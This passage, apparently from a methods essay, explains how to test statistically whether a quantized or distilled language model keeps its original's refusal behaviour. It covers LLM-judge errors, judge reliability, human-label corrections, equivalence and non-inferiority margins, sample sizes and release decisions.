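A judge that misses harmful replies will usually also understate the shift. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

judge's rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · true rate,

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If both are the same for the original and the build, the judge's shift is the true shift multiplied by TPR − FPR.

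The main judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while Kaya labeled 38.3% harmful. Kaya agreed with about 89% of the judge's harmful labels. Taking Kaya's labels as correct, the judge caught about 49% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would report only 45% of the true shift, so its 6.2 points would correspond to about 14. This underreporting accounts for more than half of the gap between its result and Kaya's.

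Kaya's figure of 19.4 points is itself imprecise. Kaya labeled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had labeled differently. In 34 of those pairs only the build's reply was harmful, and in 9 only the original's was, which adds 4.4 points to the overall shift. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. Half of the sample came from the 393 pairs in which the judge had labeled both replies harmless, so each of those 25 pairs stands for about 16 prompts and can move the result by 2.8 points. A few of Kaya's labels could therefore account for most of the 19.4 points.

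The judge's error rates may also differ between the two models. Suppose 20% of each model's replies are harmful, but the judge catches 80% of the original's harmful replies and only 60% of the build's, which are less direct. If the judge makes no other errors, the measured rate will fall from 16% to 12% even though the true rate is unchanged. A tester should therefore check the judge separately on each model's replies.

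### What more prompts can't fix

Language model judges are cheap, so a tester might try to make up for a poor one by using more prompts. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed about 350,000 judgments to find out how far that helps. Nine judges scored 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt settings each, on a scale from 0 to 5. The error variance of a system's average score is

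σ²_δ = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r),

where n_i is the number of prompts, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of times each judge scores each reply. The second term, σ²_sj/n_j, comes from judges who favor different systems. It is the counterpart of radiology's interaction between condition and reader, and it does not depend on the number of prompts.

Anand defines reliability as σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ), where σ²_s is the true variance between systems. With one judge and unlimited prompts, it can't rise above

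σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj).

If judges' preferences for particular systems vary two thirds as much as the systems themselves, this ceiling is 0.6. That was the result for prompts from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. The ceiling rose when Anand left out an older model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate of another judge:

| Prompts | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from six |
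|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns give the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts and three runs.

Better instructions helped about as much as better judges. On matched MT-Bench material, replacing a general scoring guide with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

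In a pairwise test, four judges compared each system's replies with those of a fixed baseline model and assessed which were better. This raised the ceiling almost to 1 (0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000), although only 11 systems contributed to that figure. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, and one system won 25 points more often, so judges have to see each pair in both orders.

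Anand compares many different systems rather than a model with its compressed copy, so these ceilings don't apply directly to a fidelity test. A model and its compressed copy often write in a similar style, so a judge's preference for that style may largely cancel out. But the difference to detect is probably smaller too. When Anand kept only ten leading models, differences between systems explained just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four prompt sets.

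Adding prompts still helps only up to a limit, which follows from the formula. If judges respond differently to the changes that quantization causes, a single judge's result can be very precise and still differ from what other judges would find. In Anand's data, resampling only the prompts gave intervals that were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Kaya's intervals for the model judges also come from resampling only the prompts, so they shouldn't be read as covering other judges.

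Pairwise judging could help detect a small change between an original model and its quantized or distilled version, but it doesn't measure how many replies are harmful, because a judge can prefer one of two safe refusals or one of two dangerous answers. A tester who needs the rate of harmful replies still has to label each reply.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies that Gemma 3 12B had already judged. The two models agreed 89.9% of the time overall. Agreement was 91.1% on plainly harmful requests and 86.1% on jailbreaks, but only 73.8% on questions about truthfulness. Claude was stricter about harmful content that came with a disclaimer.

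Two judges can agree on most replies and still measure different shifts. If they disagree on 10% of each model's replies, their rates can differ by up to 10 points for each model, and their shifts by up to 20. Kadadekar's list of dangerous builds stayed the same under Claude's labels, but this offers limited reassurance because the list relied on keyword counts.

Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. Kadadekar acknowledges this possibility, particularly for replies that comply behind a disclaimer. The usual formula for correlated errors shows how much it matters. If k judges have equally variable errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

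k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Six judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

Judges from one developer are especially likely to share errors. When Anand tested five openly available models as judges, they disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how each used the scale. Using the same model through a second provider added almost nothing, since the variance between the two copies was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the variance between different current models.

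Kaya's main judge was a 4-bit Qwen model, and two of the three models it judged were also Qwen models. A judge from another family would have been a better check, though the overlap doesn't show that the judge favored the Qwen models. Anand found that judges' preference for their own outputs explained at most 4.8% of the variation in which systems they favored.

Model judges are hard to treat as a random sample of readers because the available ones come from a few developers, who often train on similar data, and there is no obvious population to draw them from. The Obuchowski–Rockette model also assumes that any two readers' errors are equally correlated, which is unlikely if four judges come from one family and two from another. Anand makes a similar point about the six current judges, which came from only two developers.

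Radiologists in a study aren't usually a random sample either. Herts and colleagues deliberately chose readers with different levels of experience, and the FDA asks for representative readers, not random ones. But a radiology study is meant to predict how well radiologists will do in practice, and an average over its readers estimates that. Model judges aren't the people a harmful reply could help or hurt, so an average over them shows only how such judges tend to rate replies, and they may all be wrong.

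For most fidelity tests, it makes more sense to treat model judges as fixed, choose them from different families, and report each one's shift separately. If the shifts differ in direction, the tester should read the disputed replies before drawing a conclusion.

Each judge should also label every reply in a separate conversation. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals listed together in one prompt, with the order shuffled 200 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two judges showed a similar pattern. Shuffling the order and averaging the labels usually identified the best item, but Li and Ding show that it can give a biased comparison between two groups, however many times the judge repeats the task.

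Repeated runs also need to be checked to make sure that each judgment is new. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first exact copies, because the service had stored the earlier answers and returned them. A tester who missed this would conclude that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Adding human labels to a subsample

People are a better reference than model judges if the question is whether a person would consider a reply harmful, but they can't label everything. A common compromise is to have people label a small sample, check that the model judge mostly agrees, then use only the judge's labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes keeping the human labels in the final estimate. The model judge labels every item, people label a random sample, and the human labels are used to correct the judge's average.

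For a fidelity test, let fᵢ be the judge's label for the build's reply to prompt i minus its label for the original's. Let yᵢ be the same difference according to people, and πᵢ the probability that people label that prompt. The corrected shift over N prompts is

(1/N) · [Σ fᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ],

where the second sum includes only the prompts that people labeled. Suppose the judge finds a shift of +5 points on 1,000 prompts. On a random 100 of them, people find +9 and the judge finds +6. The corrected shift is 5 + (9 − 6) = +8 points. Because the tester controls which prompts people label, the correction works on average even if the judge is poor.

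A poor judge saves little human work, though. Suppose a test would need n* human labels without a judge. With judge labels for N items, the number of human labels it needs is

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²)],

where R² is the share of the variance in human labels that the judge's labels can predict. Kim gives an example with n* = 200 and R² = 0.7. If the judge labels 2,000 items, 65 human labels are enough. No number of judge labels can bring this below n*(1 − R²), which here is 60.

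Kaya's figures for Qwen2.5-3B imply an R² of about 0.3 for individual replies, so a judge like that could replace at most about 30% of the human labels needed to estimate one model's rate of harmful replies. For a shift, the relevant R² measures how well the judge predicts the difference between the two replies, and it could be higher or lower than 0.3.

Feng and colleagues use human labels differently, to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates and adjust the pass mark. Suppose a model passes if fewer than 25% of its replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A model at the limit would have 30% of its replies flagged. If the error rates come from 100 human labels, 25 of them harmful, the method lowers the pass mark to about 25% flagged to allow for uncertainty, which corresponds to a true harmful rate of about 19%.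 Even with 10,000 judge labels, about 98% of the variance used to set this allowance comes from the 100 human labels, so adding more judge labels would hardly help.

The method was designed to test one model against a fixed limit, so comparing two models would require error rates for both. Its advantage is that it shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that methods that correct the average directly, such as Kim's, can have more statistical power.

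A tester can also get more precision from the same number of human labels by using more of them where the judge is unreliable. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with an R² of 0.3. The best design uses 33 human labels in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. Another design with the same precision uses 150 in the first group and 45 in the second, for a total of 195.

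Kaya labeled every pair on which the judge had found a difference, but only 25 of the 393 Qwen2.5-3B pairs in which it had found no harm. Because the judge missed about half of the harmful replies, more of those 393 pairs needed labels. If agreement was low, Kaya had planned to label another 100 pairs on which the judge gave both replies the same label, but did not do so.

All of Kaya's human labels came from one person, another weakness that using several people would address. If at least four people labeled the same replies without knowing which model wrote each one, the tester could treat the labelers as readers in an Obuchowski–Rockette analysis. They would be a more plausible sample of human judgment than a panel of models, provided they resembled the people whose standards the test is meant to represent.

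## How small a difference a test can rule out

Even with good judges, a test can have too few prompts to show that a build kept the original model's behavior. Suppose the original refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the build refuses 84. The original refused 12 requests that the build answered, and the build refused 6 that the original answered. The usual significance test gives p = 0.24, so a tester might report "no significant difference" and release the build. But the 90% confidence interval for the drop in refusal rate runs from −0.9 to 12.9 percentage points, so the build may refuse as often as the original or 12 points less often. With 1,000 requests and the same percentages, the drop would be significant (p < 0.0001).

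*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can only be evidence against the assumption of no difference, never for it. To claim that a model kept its refusal behavior, a tester has to choose a margin (the largest acceptable loss) and show that the true loss is smaller.

### Three tests on the same replies

The p-value above comes from **McNemar's test**, which uses only the prompts on which the two models' labels differ. It is the probability that 18 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6. A 12-to-6 split therefore gives p = 0.24 whether the tester ran 100 prompts or 10,000, even though the measured loss is 6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.06 with 10,000.

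**Non-inferiority** means that the build is not worse than the original by more than the margin. If the build lost b refusals and gained c on n prompts, the measured loss and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n,

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

The build passes if the upper limit on its loss, d + 1.645 · SE, is below the margin. With the factor 1.645, a build whose true loss equals the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. In the example, d is 6 points and SE is 4.2, so the upper limit is 12.9 points and the build fails at a 5-point margin.

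**Equivalence** means the build differs from the original by less than the margin in either direction. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large. A build passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

A difference can be significant and still small enough for equivalence, as Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models differed significantly between the languages but by at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin. Kaya's results include most of the possible combinations. Here a positive shift means more harmful replies, and the margin is 5 points:

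| Build and test | Shift | 90% interval | Significant? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, opening supplied | 0.0 | −3.0 to +3.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, by Kaya's own labels | +0.7 | −9.1 to +10.7 | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit GGUF, jailbreaks | −2.8 | −4.7 to −0.9 | Before correction | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, jailbreaks | −2.3 | −5.9 to +1.3 | No | Yes | No |
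| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, jailbreaks | −10.3 | −13.5 to −7.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, opening supplied | +6.2 | +3.3 to +9.1 | Yes | No | No |

The first two intervals are Kaya's, and the others are new calculations from the published results.

The Llama build that complied with fewer jailbreaks passes the non-inferiority test, but its refusal rate on harmless requests in the same style rose by 5.7 points. The 90% interval for that increase is about 2.1 to 9.3 points, so the build would fail a test of over-refusal with a 5-point margin. To claim that a build behaves like its original, one needs an equivalence test.

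### How many prompts a test needs

Each prompt contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the shift, depending on whether its label changed and in which direction. If the true shift is zero, the variance of these contributions equals the churn, so the number of prompts needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × churn / margin².

The value of z₁ is 1.645, as before. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, which is the chance that a faithful build passes. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84 for non-inferiority. A faithful build can fail an equivalence test in either direction, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% on each side, and z₂ rises to 1.28. With 18.5% churn, as in Kaya's 4-bit Llama build with the opening supplied, the formula gives:

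| Margin | Prompts for non-inferiority | Prompts for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 458 | 634 |
| 3 points | 1,271 | 1,761 |
| 2 points | 2,860 | 3,961 |
| 1 point | 11,438 | 15,844 |

Kaya's 562 prompts therefore gave about 73% power to show equivalence at 5 points.

A small true loss increases the number of prompts needed because it uses up part of the margin. If the build really refuses 1 percentage point less often, showing non-inferiority takes 715 prompts at a 5-point margin and about 11,400 at a 2-point margin.

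Testing both models on the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If each model had its own set, the variance would depend on the rates of harmful replies, and at the original Llama's rate of 30.6%, the test would need about 2.3 times as many prompts per model. Singh found savings of 2.3 to 14.7 times on accuracy benchmarks. The tester can estimate churn from a pilot run, which should include the same mix of borderline and ordinary prompts as the main test.

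Singh's published sample sizes are probably too small for equivalence tests. They use 0.84 for z₂, and Singh justifies the one-sided z₁ in the appendix but doesn't adjust z₂. At those sample sizes the margin is 2.49 standard errors wide, so a faithful build passes only if the measured shift falls within 0.84 standard errors of zero, which has about a 60% chance of happening, not the stated 80%. Lakens's formula uses a larger z₂, which raises Singh's sample sizes by about 39%. For MMLU at a 2-point margin, the typical requirement rises from 2,164 questions to about 3,000.

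### What published claims leave out

Singh searched papers on compression methods, official pages for quantized models and software vendors' documentation for claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. Sixteen claims met the study's rules. None came with a margin declared in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks the claim was about, although three sources released such results for other tasks. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number measured in the evaluation itself.

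Singh could assess eleven of the sixteen claims, because the other five reported too little or used an unsuitable measure. Ten of the eleven evaluations had enough questions for a 2-point margin. The exception was the GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. Singh calls this case uncertain because the paper didn't report churn, and a lower estimate of churn would reduce the requirement to 1,364. With the larger z₂, that lower requirement becomes about 1,890, so the evaluation falls short across the range of churn that Singh considered. The other ten are still large enough. These sample sizes don't show whether the compressed models were equivalent.

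The 1,707 published comparisons Singh collected are often much smaller. Only 4.9% for older community-made models and 17.2% for one vendor's newer models showed equivalence within 2 points. Most, 69% and 78% respectively, showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

Medicine has had the same problem. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

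Singh proposes a five-line standard for reporting such claims:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn next to the net difference.
4. Give the number of items tested and the number required.
5. Release the results for each item.

The standard works for refusals too, if the judge gives each reply a yes-or-no label. The tester would also have to name the judge, since an interval based only on prompts leaves out variation among judges. Publishing every reply could spread harmful instructions, so Kaya released the label for each prompt and withheld the replies.

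### How radiology sets margins

In their study of simulated liver lesions, Herts and colleagues accepted a loss of less than 10% in the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They chose the number of scans based on that margin and the use of six readers. For the thin version of the artificial abdomen, reducing X-ray exposure by two thirds with conventional reconstruction lowered the average AUC from 0.990 to 0.917, a loss of 0.073 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.09). This counted as non-inferior, although detection had clearly become worse. For the larger version, the same reduction lowered the AUC by 0.137 and failed the non-inferiority test.

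The result for the thin version depends on the 10% margin, and the paper gives no clinical reason for choosing it. At a 5% margin, both versions would have failed. Their different results are another reason to report languages and types of harm separately.

A strict margin doesn't help if it applies to the wrong measure. Sender, Böttcher and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography*, compared two ways of scanning patients for blood clots in the lungs. The newer method used 41% less radiation and reconstructed the images with a neural network. They allowed up to 5% more image noise, which they judged clinically unimportant, and applied a similar margin to radiologists' ratings of image quality. The newer method passed easily, with 39% less noise in the main lung artery. But the study didn't analyze how accurately radiologists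 found clots.

Sender and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to set margins for CT image quality. Their 0.2-point margin on a 5-point rating scale was stricter than the 0.5 points some other studies had used. Even so, a doctor learns more from the wide margin on lesion detection than from the narrow margin on noise. A 1% margin on perplexity would likewise reveal little about refusal.

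### Choosing a margin for refusal

Whoever makes a build has a reason to prefer a wide margin, because it requires fewer prompts and lets more builds pass. For psychology studies without a natural limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. If refusal tests followed that advice, small tests would be rewarded with wider margins. A test with 100 prompts and 18.5% churn would have an equivalence margin of 12.6 points.

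A better starting point is the harm the extra replies would do. If a service receives a million requests a year for help with a certain kind of fraud, a loss of 2 percentage points means 20,000 more harmful replies. The people responsible for the service should set the margin with experts on that harm and write it down before the test. For widely used models, an outside auditor or regulator could set the widest margin allowed, because the people harmed by the replies have no say in the company's decision.

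The right margin depends on the kind of harm and on how often the original model complies with harmful requests. A 5-point increase may be tolerable for rude jokes, but not for instructions for making explosives. If the original complies with 1% of requests for such instructions, a 5-point margin would let the build comply six times as often. For these requests, a tester should limit the build's total rate of harmful replies as well as its difference from the original. Over-refusal needs its own margin, which could be wider for a general chatbot than for one that gives medical information.

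Testers sometimes choose the margin after seeing the results. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, did so openly when comparing 24 GGUF files of a coding model. The 3-point margin gave the same verdicts as any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 would have, a fairly narrow range. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats limits derived from the data as "exclusion bounds". These bounds show how large an effect the data rule out, but not whether a smaller effect would be acceptable.

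A build can also pass because the test is too easy. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* warns that a study may be unable to detect a difference that exists in the real world. If both models refuse all 600 obvious requests, the build passes at almost any margin, even if it has become much easier to jailbreak. One safeguard is to check that a model known to refuse less often than it used to, such as Kharinaev and colleagues' abliterated Llama, fails the same test.

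### Rare failures

If a build gives no harmful replies to 300 requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A build with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. In general, if a build has no failures in n prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 different prompts with no failures.

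Some standard methods for calculating confidence intervals fail when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, some models refused all 100 prompts in at least one of the languages. Resampling those results always gives 100%, so the interval shrinks to a single point. For these cases, the study used the Wilson interval, which gave a range of 96% to 100%.

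The 3/n rule assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker can succeed by searching for a wording that works. Asking the same 300 questions ten times also doesn't provide 3,000 independent prompts.

### Many categories at once

A tester who checks 20 categories of harm for significant losses, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one by accident, if the categories are independent and nothing has changed. Holm's correction deals with this by requiring the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on.

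Requiring a build to pass in every category limits wrong releases without a correction for multiple tests, because one excessive loss is enough to block the build. But a perfectly faithful build often fails by chance. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, the build passes all ten only 11% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs about 98% power. With 18.5% churn and a 5-point non-inferiority margin, that takes about 990 prompts per category instead of 458, or nearly 10,000 in total.

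A tester who doesn't have the resources for this could set strict margins for the few most dangerous categories and combine the rest. The tester still needs to correct for multiple comparisons when reporting only the categories that passed, or when claiming that a build is safe for certain uses because those categories passed. Correction can also change a result. Patodiya compared 4-bit files with the most precise file tested at each of several model sizes. After Holm's correction, two sizes narrowly passed for non-inferiority by one calculation (p = 0.041) and narrowly failed by another (p = 0.051).

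### Losses that add up

A model may be compressed several times, as when a developer distills a student, a second company quantizes it to 8 bits, and a user converts that copy to 4 bits. If each step lowers the refusal rate by 2 percentage points, every step could stay within a 3-point margin even though the total drop is 6 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly warns that its own limits apply to one tested setting and don't rule out small changes building up over repeated runs.

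Losses can accumulate over successive versions, so testers should compare every version with the same original and apply the margin to the total loss. This requires keeping the original's weights, software and replies. If testers replace the original with a newer version, they should first compare the two so that the record still includes the loss accumulated up to that point.

### The release decision

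The tester should run the exact file that users will get, because its name doesn't define its contents. In Patodiya's collection, the smallest model's file labeled q3_K_M contained no 3-bit weights and averaged 5.66 bits per weight. The 3-billion-parameter model solved only 7 of 542 coding tasks with its q3_K_M file, but 366 with its q4_K_M file. An ordinary llama.cpp conversion produced the same weights as the low-scoring file, so the download wasn't damaged. Patodiya identified each file by its digest, a code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do.

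The settings, including the software version and maximum reply length, should also match the product's, and the scoring has to stay the same. In one of Singh's experiments, changing only the rule that extracted final answers from the same replies raised a model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Someone should also read a sample of ordinary replies, because a refusal rate can miss other faults. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, compared with none of the original model's.

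If the test shows non-inferiority on both harmful and harmless requests, the build can go ahead. If it shows a loss beyond the margin, the tester needs a different build. If the result is inconclusive, the tester needs either more prompts or a claim no stronger than the interval supports. Planning the larger sample in advance removes the temptation to keep adding prompts until the build passes. An 8-bit build is a sensible alternative when memory allows, since none of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction.

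Trying many builds until one passes makes a mistake more likely. If ten builds each have a true loss exactly at the margin, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The tester should therefore confirm the chosen build on fresh prompts.

Any change to the file or settings calls for another test. Even quantizing the same model again with the same method can change its scores. In five of eight comparisons by Singh, changing only the sample of calibration text changed whether GPTQ or AWQ scored better.

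Some changes need little work to check. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested a technique that speeds up a model by having a smaller model propose tokens, which the main model accepts or rejects. Of 27 comparisons with ordinary decoding, 25 showed equivalence within 3 points. The other two were knowledge tests where both scores were at the upper limit and the interval formula failed. Replacing the small model with one trained to prefer harmful answers changed none of 4,006 outputs. When a model always picks the most likely token, a tester can therefore compare the text first and send only the changed replies to a judge. But the study had only 100 plainly harmful requests, and its results don't cover random sampling.

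For the same reason, audits and laws should name the version tested. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, increasingly rely on evaluations. Ferrara wants those evaluations to state the precision and configuration, and wants quantized builds to get new tests that include open-ended answers in several languages.

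Stating the precision would take little effort, but "4-bit" alone wouldn't identify a build, so an audit should also give the file's digest, the software and the settings. Developers can't reasonably test every copy that strangers make of an open model. A rule could require them to test the builds they release themselves, and require companies that deploy other people's builds to test those. A hobbyist who uploads a conversion may never run such a test, but if the audit includes the digest, users could at least check whether their file is the one the auditor examined.
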